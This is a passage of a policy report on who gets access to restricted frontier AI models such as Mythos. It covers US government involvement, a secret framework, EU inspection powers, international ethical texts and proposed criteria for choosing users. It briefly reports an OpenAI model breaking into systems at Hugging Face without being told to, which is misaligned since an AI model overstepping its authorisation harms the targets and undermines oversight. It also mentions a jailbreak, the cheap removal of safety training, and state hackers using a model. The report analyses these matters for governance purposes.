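The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a July report from CNBC that the government would now have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said approval would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. The executive order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes,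 but had not given it any power over who could use a model.

A White House official disputed the report, saying that companies take part voluntarily and that the government gives no "approvals for AI releases". This only partly answers the report, which was about lists of users. A company could be free to release a model and still be unwilling to give a customer access if an official objected.

Anthropic's later rules suggest a narrower role for the government than CNBC's sources described. By December, the rules mentioned joint review with the government only for the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. Anthropic also vets parts of the government. On 1 December it opened Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud service, but these teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic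 Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies still did not know what the framework contained.

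Some details of Trump's AI framework leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) also reported that the framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly rules out restrictions on open models after their release.

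The exclusion has a practical reason. The US government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a Chinese developer has little reason to submit its models to Washington. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". But the exclusion also limits what the framework can achieve. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. That result does not show that Kimi K3 is as good as they are at breaking into computers. If an open model reaches that level, restricting who can use closed models will protect much less.

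In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the preview. The harm to developers of open models may be slight if the framework does not apply to them. A small company building a closed model is worse off because it cannot tell whether its product will be covered, and so cannot plan for a month's delay, while its largest competitors can.

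The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and no news of its publication had appeared by early December.

### What is a trusted partner?

By the end of June, people were using "trusted partner" in several ways. Under the executive order, a trusted partner gets a covered model before its general release. In Lutnick's letter, the trusted partners were organisations allowed to regain access to Mythos 5 while others remained without it. OpenAI used the term for the first customers of GPT-5.6. No published rule connects these groups, so a bank that regained access to Mythos 5 in June cannot tell whether it also counts as trusted for OpenAI's next model, or whom to ask.

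After the August meeting, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know who was on the list of trusted partners. In October, Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible for a status that has no established criteria. She also objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments. They already work for the same agencies and take no money from developers, though she concedes that adding an assessor would take more time.

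### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results.

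The Accord deals with the danger that models will break into systems without being told to, as OpenAI's had done at Hugging Face. None of its promises concerns who may use a model. An auditor might find that a company monitors its approved customers badly, but would have no reason to ask whether it had turned away the right applicants.

According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), there is no formal way to enforce the Accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to appoint their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027. It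 could address access, but its announced task is much broader.

### How the European Union gets access

The European Union has set out its power to inspect AI models in a published law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can demand information and documents about a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. In the Royal United Services Institute's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British security think tank, contrasts these powers with the US order. She objects that the US version depends on a classified threshold and on criteria that nobody outside can see, though she does not think that government access is new or necessarily illegitimate.

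On testing, a developer in Paris can read which powers the EU's AI Office has over its model, while a developer in Texas that was not invited to the White House cannot read the US framework. The AI Office's powers can still work badly, though. Hurel reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define the term.

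The two articles offer no alternative to the American system for choosing users. They let European officials examine a model, but they do not give access to a European hospital that wants to check its own software with it. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, its European customers lost access too.

Other governments have had to seek access as users. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, was being considered for access to Mythos in June and later received it, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. It has kept its tests small to avoid exposing sensitive government data to a model on servers it does not control. The directive also shut out Australia's security agencies. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic member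 of the US Congress, has said it was wrong to withhold Mythos from close intelligence allies.

### The security case for government selection

The administration bases its case on the danger of the models. The executive order describes advanced AI as a source of strength that also raises new national security considerations, and it states that the purpose of early access is to protect critical infrastructure. If a model can find and exploit flaws in the software of power grids and banks, giving the wrong users access could hurt people far beyond the company and its customers.

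A government may also be better placed to spot a bad applicant. Anthropic can check a company's registration and security certificates, but an intelligence agency may know that the company is a front for a hostile state and be unable to tell Anthropic how it knows. By Anthropic's account the threat is real, since a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. But Hurel argues that the attackers did not need a restricted model, because they had built good tools around an ordinary one.

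There is good reason to classify the test. A developer that knew exactly what it contained could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry American officials most. The case for hiding what a hospital must do to become a trusted partner is much weaker, because an honest applicant needs that information and a list of required safeguards gives an attacker little help.

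The government could also secure access for defenders that matter to the public but not to a company's sales. The order names rural hospitals and local utilities, which may not have a security team or the money to hire one. Early access does seem to help defenders. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk. The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many they repaired. Anthropic had also begun choosing the participants before the order existed, so the figure is better evidence for early access than for selection by the government.

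### Access as a security matter

Hurel's main criticism is that governments and companies have "securitised" access. In security studies, securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. She accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but worries that a few people now decide who may use the models, on terms the public cannot see and with little of the debate and disclosure that ordinary politics would require.

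She expects access to fragment, because each company and government sets its own tiers without publishing criteria or offering recourse to those who miss out. She also expects countries other than the United States to be excluded. Finally, she expects the US government to be able to capture the companies and shape what they sell, because each company has to negotiate with it alone.

The case for capture depends on how voluntary the US system is. The executive order does not penalise companies for staying out. But the June directive showed that the government could shut down a company's best models within hours by other means, and OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks later. Anthropic was in an especially weak position because the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. There is no public evidence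 that the directive was a reprisal, but a company in that position would still think hard before declining a voluntary request.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Roytburg and Nolan, who quote both, add that officials could favour some companies over others, and that a company they passed over would have nowhere to appeal.

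Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the order is a step in the right direction but warns that its vague criteria could let an administration punish companies it is in conflict with, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The White House answered the charge of licensing by telling CNBC that participation is voluntary and the government approves no releases. The order's ban on mandatory licensing supports that reply legally, but it does not help a company find out why officials objected to one of its customers.

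In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to The Indian Express. The NSA decides which models the government sees first, so it may also want those models for its own attacks. Under the order, the government's early access is subject to limits on use, but the public does not know what they are. Hurel asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period that could be agreed on. The bargaining between 90 days and 14 suggests that 30 was a compromise.

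Exclusion could also defeat the purpose of the controls. Hurel expects countries that can lose access to a model overnight to build their own or turn to open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, reached a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. When Kimi K3 came out in July, he wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

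## What does existing ethical guidance say about access?

International bodies published ethical guidance on AI well before companies began choosing who could use Mythos or Astra. Most of it favours wide access, safeguards against misuse and remedies for people whom AI harms. It gives much less detail on who may use a dangerous capability, for what purpose, under which safeguards, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. The hospital that wants an exploit to test its own repair would need guidance on these points if Anthropic turned it down.

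### Four international texts

The right to science is the closest thing in international law to a right of access. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty, recognises this as everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. *General comment No. 25* (2020) sets out how the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets that right. The committee counts information technology among the applications of science and discusses AI by name. Its comments carry weight as interpretation but do not themselves bind states, and the United States has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

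Other texts deal with AI directly. Governments adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021, and applying it is voluntary. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is not legally binding either. The OECD revised it in May 2024, partly to deal with misuse.

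The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further by drawing up a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, and the database recorded no entry into force.

### Who should have access?

The texts start from the idea that everyone should benefit. The UN committee wants states to ensure that "everyone has equal access to the applications of science". UNESCO wants the benefits of AI to be "available and accessible to all". The OECD less directly asks governments to foster access to a "digital ecosystem for trustworthy AI", which includes AI technologies, data and computing infrastructure.

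None of these clauses makes an exception for dangerous capabilities. UNESCO includes "dual use" in a list of ethical issues but gives no rule for handling it. Read literally, equal access would mean giving Mythos to attackers as well as hospitals. That can't be the intention, since each body also calls for protection against harm, but none of the texts specifies when preventing harm justifies restricting access.

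All four texts oppose discrimination. The UN committee adds that states should stop laboratories and other private bodies from applying "discriminatory criteria". That rule would prohibit rejecting a hospital because of its director's religion. It is less clear whether the rule would prohibit requiring a current security certificate, which a small hospital may be unable to afford.

The US directive of June 2026 is harder to judge. It excluded foreign nationals, and the committee lists national origin among the forbidden grounds. However, citizenship is not quite the same as national origin, and the committee lets states limit the right to science under certain conditions.

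The committee also gives some guidance on ranking applicants. It says states must ensure access to applications of science that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health" and similar rights. If a developer could serve either a hospital or a bank but not both, this would favour the hospital, provided the hospital needed the model to keep treating patients. But the duty falls on states, so a developer that chose the bank would break no rule in the comment.

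### When may a state limit access?

The UN committee has the most exact test. Any limit on the right to science must satisfy three conditions from the Covenant:

1. The limit has a basis in law.
2. It promotes "the general welfare in a democratic society".
3. It is compatible with the nature of the right.

The committee takes the third condition to mean that the limit must leave the core of the right intact and be proportionate to its aim. The state must choose the least restrictive measure that could reasonably achieve the aim, and the burden of that measure must not outweigh its benefit.

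The June directive would probably meet the first two conditions, since it was an export control and officials presented it as a protection against cyberattacks. It looks weaker on the third, because Anthropic later dealt with the reported jailbreak by adding a classifier, which kept the model in use and restricted people far less than a suspension. Officials could reply that the classifier did not exist on 12 June and that they had to act at once. To decide which argument is stronger, an outsider would need to know how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the government never explained in detail.

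The test is hard to apply when a company restricts access by its own choice. Anthropic made its own decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April, so there was no law to examine. The committee does want states to impose "human rights due diligence" on big technology companies, meaning a duty to look for and prevent harm to people's rights, but it does not explain what that duty would require of a company choosing its customers.

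The same comment also argues for caution, citing the precautionary principle that a state should act against a possible unacceptable harm even before the science is certain. The committee applies this principle more readily to the uses of science than to research, because a state that limits the content of research faces "a strict burden of justification". A biologist who asks Mythos how to alter a viral shell is using an application of science to do research, and the comment has no rule for cases that involve both.

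For controversial cases, the committee recommends that the public deliberate on whether a risk is acceptable. They can do so only if someone publishes information about the risk. In the United States, the test for covered models is classified and the framework built around it is unpublished, so the public has little information to use.

### Purposes and safeguards

The OECD's AI principles come closest to describing the problem that restricted models are meant to solve. Since 2024 they have called on developers and users to adopt safeguards against "intentional misuse" that are appropriate to the context and the state of the art. They also call for AI systems to remain safe under foreseeable misuse.

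Developers could cite these clauses equally well to justify keeping a model from the public or releasing a similar one to everyone with filters. The principles do not specify how strong the safeguards should be, or who may use a model with some safeguards switched off.

UNESCO asks governments to work with researchers to "investigate, prevent and mitigate" malicious uses. It also rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). Its principle of proportionality requires anyone who uses AI to justify the method by a legitimate aim. This principle applies more naturally to the hospital's decision to use Mythos than to Anthropic's decision to supply it.

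Under the Council of Europe convention, each state must consider whether to ban or suspend "certain uses" of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could use this clause to forbid a purpose, such as automated censorship, but the clause doesn't help it choose between two applicants for access who both want to test their own software.

States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A government that decided on security grounds who could use a cyber model could therefore keep those decisions outside the convention.

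States can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles and Ukraine other measures, while the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A developer could argue that its choice of customers is such an aspect.

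### What can a rejected applicant do?

The answer depends on whether software or a person turned the applicant down. When Fable's classifier blocks the hospital engineer's request, an AI system has produced the decision. The OECD says people adversely affected by an AI system should have enough information to "challenge its output", and Anthropic partly meets this by letting her report the block as a mistake. The Council of Europe convention also provides for contesting decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, where the system could significantly affect human rights.

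Neither clause helps much if Anthropic's staff reject the hospital's application to use Mythos, because the hospital is then objecting to a human decision about an AI system, and there may be no output from the system to challenge.

UNESCO has the most useful clause for that situation. It recommends that individuals be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a staff member who can "review and correct" it. The surrounding text is about decisions made with AI, but the wording is broad enough to cover a refusal of access if access counts as a right. The clause would give the hospital more recourse than Anthropic's published rules, which only let it apply again. But it refers to individuals, while the higher tiers of Anthropic's programme admit only organisations. The reviewer could also be an employee of the company, who would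 presumably apply the company's criteria.

The UN committee holds that people can enforce the right to science in court, and that states should provide remedies for victims of multinational companies they control. A judge would still need a standard for deciding whether a company was wrong to refuse access, and the committee's comment gives one only for discrimination and for limits that states impose.

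The table sets out how far each text gets.

| Text | Who may use a dangerous capability | For what purpose | Under which safeguards | Recourse after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN committee | Everyone, subject to lawful limits; no criteria for choosing users | Priority for health and other basic rights | Precaution and impact assessments | Courts and other remedies, with no specific standard for a company's refusal |
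| UNESCO | Everyone; no rule for dual use | No mass surveillance or social scoring | Risk assessment and prevention of malicious use | Reasons and a review, if the decision affects a right |
| OECD | Not stated | Not stated | Protection against misuse, as the context requires | Challenge to an AI system's output only |
| Council of Europe | Not stated | States consider banning certain uses | Risk management, with testing before first use where appropriate | Complaint about a violation of human rights resulting from AI |

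### Company safety frameworks

A company could give more specific guidance than a treaty because it knows its models and customers. Several developers have published safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding protections when a model crosses a threshold.

In 2024, AI developers' safety frameworks contained little about access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described developers' access decisions as often "ad hoc, opaque" and based on too little evidence. Anthropic's framework mentioned access controls and a tiered system. OpenAI's framework restricted dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework contained a protocol for deciding who would get a model and in what form.

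Kembery and Reed trace part of the problem to how the frameworks measured risk. Many assigned a risk category to a model without accounting for how the type of access might change it. A model that is safe enough behind a monitored chat window may be dangerous if people can download it. Developers also did not explain in the frameworks how they sorted users into groups, or which threats each group posed. Kembery and Reed propose that companies publish a procedure for such decisions.

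The criticism applies to the frameworks of 2024, before the trusted access programmes existed, and those programmes have since filled some of the gaps. Their rules on users and purposes are far more precise than those in any of the international texts, but each company wrote its own rules and can change them without anyone else's agreement.

### In what sense is shared guidance missing?

A lack of shared ethical guidance on access may mean that nobody has written any, that different bodies follow different versions, or that experts agree but the public has not heard about it. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

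Some guidance already exists. A government that wanted to restrict a model could apply the UN committee's three conditions now, and a company could adopt UNESCO's rule on giving reasons without waiting for a new treaty.

The documents support the claim that guidance exists but is not shared, though this is true only of the working rules, since the principles are widely shared. All four international texts oppose discrimination, call for protection against harm and provide for some kind of challenge or remedy. The working rules differ from one programme to the next, and the US government keeps some of its rules secret. A developer could accept every shared principle and still not know whether a small testing firm should need one certified tester or two.

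People who work on access have reported the same gap. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a meeting on 12 May 2026 of about 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy institutions. According to the summary, there is "still no shared operational definition of access, risk, or appropriate safeguards". An operational definition is one that two people could apply to the same case and expect the same answer. The group began developing one by rating risks such as stolen login details as low, medium or high and matching them with protections.

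The meeting was about access for evaluators, regulators and researchers, so its finding may not apply to customers like the hospital. The summary is also one institute's account of the discussion, and Hurel wrote it, so it is not independent support for her argument that governments and companies have securitised access. Still, the confusion over "trusted partner" in June suggests that customers' access was no better defined.

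The claim that experts agree without the public knowing it is harder to test. A text that governments adopt shows what their negotiators could accept, which may be less than what experts agree on. The RUSI meeting counts against the idea that experts already share working definitions, though its participants did agree that they needed a common framework. Some civil society groups also regard the basic question as open. After OpenAI limited its biology model GPT-Rosalind to trusted users, the Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asked who defines a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair treatment.

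Only a survey could show how far experts and the public agree. It would have to use the same concrete cases for both groups, such as the hospital and the bank competing for one place, because nearly everyone would say yes to "responsible access". Unlike the public, the companies invited in August have seen the White House framework, but knowing what the government decided is no evidence that experts agree on who should get access.

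## What criteria have been proposed for choosing users?

Since 2024, researchers, biosecurity groups and industry bodies have proposed rules for choosing who may use a restricted model. These rules come closer than the international texts to resolving a case like the hospital's. They differ mainly over whether applicants should get access for being trustworthy or for protecting many other people.

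### Differential access for cyber defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, contains the most detailed proposal for cybersecurity. It concerns differential access, the practice of deliberately giving some groups, usually defenders, earlier or fuller access than others. IAPS objects that developers often consider how criminals could misuse a capability without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, attackers may still steal it or build their own, and defenders will be unprepared. IAPS calls this danger an "offensive overhang".

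IAPS describes three approaches. The first, promoting access, suits modest capabilities, such as those that open-weight models already have. The developer may publish the model openly and also offer discounts or technical help to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it.

Under the "manage access" approach, the developer checks applicants and gives different groups different versions of a more dangerous model. In IAPS's example, a major operating-system developer gets the full model with minimal safeguards. A start-up or a security researcher gets a version that can write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw but can't plan a detailed attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with its ordinary safeguards.

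Deny by default is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the hacking abilities of a state. Only a few defenders use the model directly, but the developer or a government could run it on behalf of others, for example to simulate an attack by a hostile state and tell the target what to repair.

To choose between these approaches, a developer first measures what the model can do. IAPS suggests a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), with a human expert at 4. A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. Applicants generally have to show more when the model is more capable.

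IAPS proposes that developers judge applicants on their maturity (how well an organisation protects itself and how ready it is to use AI) and their criticality (how much others depend on it). Every applicant should have at least moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, a way to oversee its use of the model and a record of resolving security incidents. The developer can then compare applicants on market share, customers, certificates, references from peers and ties to hostile countries.

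Three kinds of applicant get priority:

- Keystone defenders, such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, are both critical and mature. IAPS recalls that when attackers hid code in an update from one software supplier, SolarWinds, they breached 18,000 organisations.
- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many power and water companies, matter just as much but have little capacity to adopt the tools.
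- Force multipliers, such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical themselves but can find flaws in software that many others use.

One of IAPS's worked schemes would help the independent researcher, who can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme and so can't use Mythos to develop exploits. Suppose she suspects a flaw in an open-source library that thousands of programs use. An exploit would show the library's maintainers that they should fix this flaw before others. When she asks the ordinary model for one, a filter blocks the request. She then applies for authorisation, and the developer checks her identity and whether she is a genuine researcher. If it approves her, she has to confirm her identity whenever she uses the advanced features. The developer also logs her activity in more detail than an ordinary user's, which helps it notice if somebody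 steals her account.

The scheme could cover tens of thousands of people. But IAPS expects researchers like her to be among the first to lose access if models become much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for dual-use content in general, in which only verified users would receive it. Verifying users would supply some of the context that a filter like Fable's classifier lacks. The proposal is high-level, and its success would depend on how well the provider verifies people.

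IAPS's proposal is weakest on the organisations that most need help. It strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to defenders that meet the baseline, which includes being able to adopt the technology, but it also prioritises low-maturity critical actors, which by definition don't have enough of that ability. IAPS proposes reaching them mainly through the security companies that serve them. A hospital with no testing team would be protected this way only if it could pay such a company or somebody subsidised the service.

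Such organisations may also need something simpler than a restricted model. IAPS lists five attacks on critical infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. It found that all five involved misconfigured systems, such as remote logins without a second security check, while attackers exploited software vulnerabilities in only two. IAPS chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common each problem is, but they suggest that a utility could gain more from a tool that checks its settings than from one that writes exploits.

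Using market share as a criterion favors large companies, and access then gives them an advantage over smaller competitors. IAPS acknowledges that differential access may create competition problems but leaves them for others to study. It also concedes that a developer cannot easily justify a restriction without a detailed account of who might attack, how, and at what cost, and that researchers have not yet produced enough such accounts.

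### Procedures for access decisions

IAPS recommends that companies write differential access into their safety frameworks. Kembery and Reed proposed that these frameworks include a Responsible Access Policy, in which a company would explain how it tests a model under each kind of access, how it assesses each group of users, and what evidence would lead it to grant or withdraw access.

They suggest that companies present the results in a matrix. The rows are groups of users: governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are kinds of access: a chat window, an API, an API that allows retraining, and a download of the weights. Each cell shows whether the evidence supports giving the group that kind of access, counts against it, or is still insufficient to decide.

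If a group of university researchers wanted to retrain a model, the company would test whether retraining makes the model more dangerous or its safeguards easier to bypass. It would also estimate how much skill, time and money such researchers have. If the evidence remained unclear, it could let them work through a closely monitored API for a while and then decide. It would need stronger evidence before letting them download the weights.

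The matrix is designed to assess groups, so a company cannot use it to judge whether a particular applicant is trustworthy. Kembery and Reed want companies to define terms such as "trusted third-parties" carefully but do not offer a definition, so a company with an excellent matrix could still choose its trusted partners by instinct.

In the companion paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) address governments and international bodies as well as companies. They argue that experts have too little evidence about what each kind of access lets people do, and that a bad decision in one country can create risks everywhere. They also worry about too much restriction. For example, a ban on retraining could particularly hurt speakers of languages that models handle badly, because it would stop outsiders from improving the models.

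Under the paper's timetable, companies should publish their access policies within a year, including criteria for granting, withdrawing and refusing access. After about 18 months, governments should consider making good practice a legal requirement and work out how to help people who lose access. International discussions about shared commitments would take three years or more. The paper mostly lists research to do and policies to write, and an official who followed it would still have to decide what counts as a good reason to refuse someone access.

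Companies have since put some of these proposals into practice. Anthropic publishes a list of the documents it wants from applicants for each tier of its cyber programme, and OpenAI lists the factors it weighs. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says developers now use differential access to supply key defenders. Project Glasswing's criterion, the damage an attack on the partner's code could do, is close to what IAPS means by criticality. These similarities don't show that the companies took their ideas from the proposals.

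The companies have adopted much less of the advice about withdrawing access. Kembery and Reed want a company to commit in advance to the conditions under which it would withdraw access, but Anthropic's cyber programme and OpenAI's biology programme leave this largely to the company's discretion. The international work has also made little progress. The experts who met at RUSI in May 2026 still had no shared definition of access.

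### Tiers based on the model

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) start by classifying the AI system. They propose using three tiers to narrow access as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
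| 2. AI for Exploration | Research and development | Users who register and identify themselves, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or restricted, depending on capability |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most demanding and consequential work | Vetted organisations with approved purposes, whose use the provider records | Not available to the public |

Toh and Jain would forbid public downloads in the top tier because safeguards are easy to remove from a copy. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the altered versions that people later share.

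A regulator or an independent body would place each system in a tier by looking at four things: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Each produces a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company sells a frontier model as a mathematics tutor. Its declared use would place it in Tier 1, and its low autonomy and harmless subject might too. But its capability would place it in Tier 3, and the highest of the four tiers applies, so the company cannot avoid the restrictions by describing a powerful model as educational.

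A second formula limits how widely anyone may offer the system. The breadth of access, X, runs from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads and must not exceed a limit, B(C, A, D, S). B is the widest access that keeps the expected risk below a maximum set by the regulator. It never rises as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and never falls as the developer demonstrates more safety. The formula is precise, but Toh and Jain give no maximum and no way to calculate the risk, so a regulator could not use it alone to set the limit.

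Fable, which is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, is also a difficult case for the rule. Toh and Jain let good safeguards widen access within a tier, but not move a frontier model to a lower tier. Read literally, their rule would require withdrawing Fable from the general public. IAPS would allow the public release if the safeguards reduced the model's dangerous capabilities enough.

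The tiers describe systems in much more detail than users, which is their main weakness for a company choosing between applicants. Access to Tier 3 depends on "legitimate need" and "organizational responsibility", but Toh and Jain explain neither. The hospital and the bank would both appear to qualify. Toh and Jain also acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

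### Managed access to biological tools

Biosecurity specialists have proposed more exact checks on users. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They drew on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and on a workshop in September 2025. The paper covers specialised tools trained on biological data, though the same checks could be applied to a frontier model with similar abilities.

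One proposal sorts tools into four risk levels and sets looser requirements for people who use a tool through a hosted service than for people who get their own copy.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2. Low | Covers many forms of life, but nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
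| 3. Medium | Designs variants of the adeno-associated virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Learned from the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data to confirm its predictions | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A gene-therapy company might want to alter the shell of the adeno-associated virus so that patients' immune systems do not attack it. The tool for this is at level 3. To use it through a service, a scientist at the company needs little more than a working email address and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. To download it, she may also have to show identification or join a video call. The provider would look for signs that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a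 relevant mission. If the tool were at level 4, the provider would also check her project, perhaps by reading the grant documents or calling a colleague who knows the plans.

These checks concern the scientist and her project, while OpenAI's form for biology access mostly covers how the institution manages its staff. Carter and Butchello based their checks on the way companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. For dangerous sequences, those companies often also ask a biosafety officer to sign an approval. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool produces only a design, and somebody still has to make the organism.

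Several other biosecurity documents rate the danger rather than the user. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published an index of biological tools that helps developers judge how much a tool could assist misuse. Carter and Butchello use it to assign risk levels. They also draw on two US National Academies reports, one on assessing new capabilities in synthetic biology and the other listing seven kinds of worrying experiment. A developer could use these documents to decide that a tool needs restrictions, but would still need NTI's framework or a similar one to decide who gets access.

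The framework's main weakness is its idea of legitimacy. Carter and Butchello recognise that the usual evidence of legitimacy favours scientists at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They want providers to accept a reasonable explanation when that evidence is missing. But they also want providers to apply criteria consistently, and two reviewers could easily disagree about which explanations are reasonable. They say the decision ultimately rests on the good faith of whoever makes it.

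Identity checks can also put off honest people. One interviewee warned that some scientists might not give their names for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others said that a service run by a US government laboratory could raise problems of trust, since foreign scientists might find it difficult to take part.

The risk levels are still imprecise. A month after publishing the framework, NTI announced that it would next define them clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is developing managed access for its own AI system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. A funder like CEPI already knows many of the scientists it works with, which makes them easier to verify than scientists it doesn't know.

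General-purpose models could weaken all these arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that frontier systems may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open-source software. Denying an applicant the tool would then achieve little unless frontier developers also restrict that ability in their models.

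### Proposals from industry

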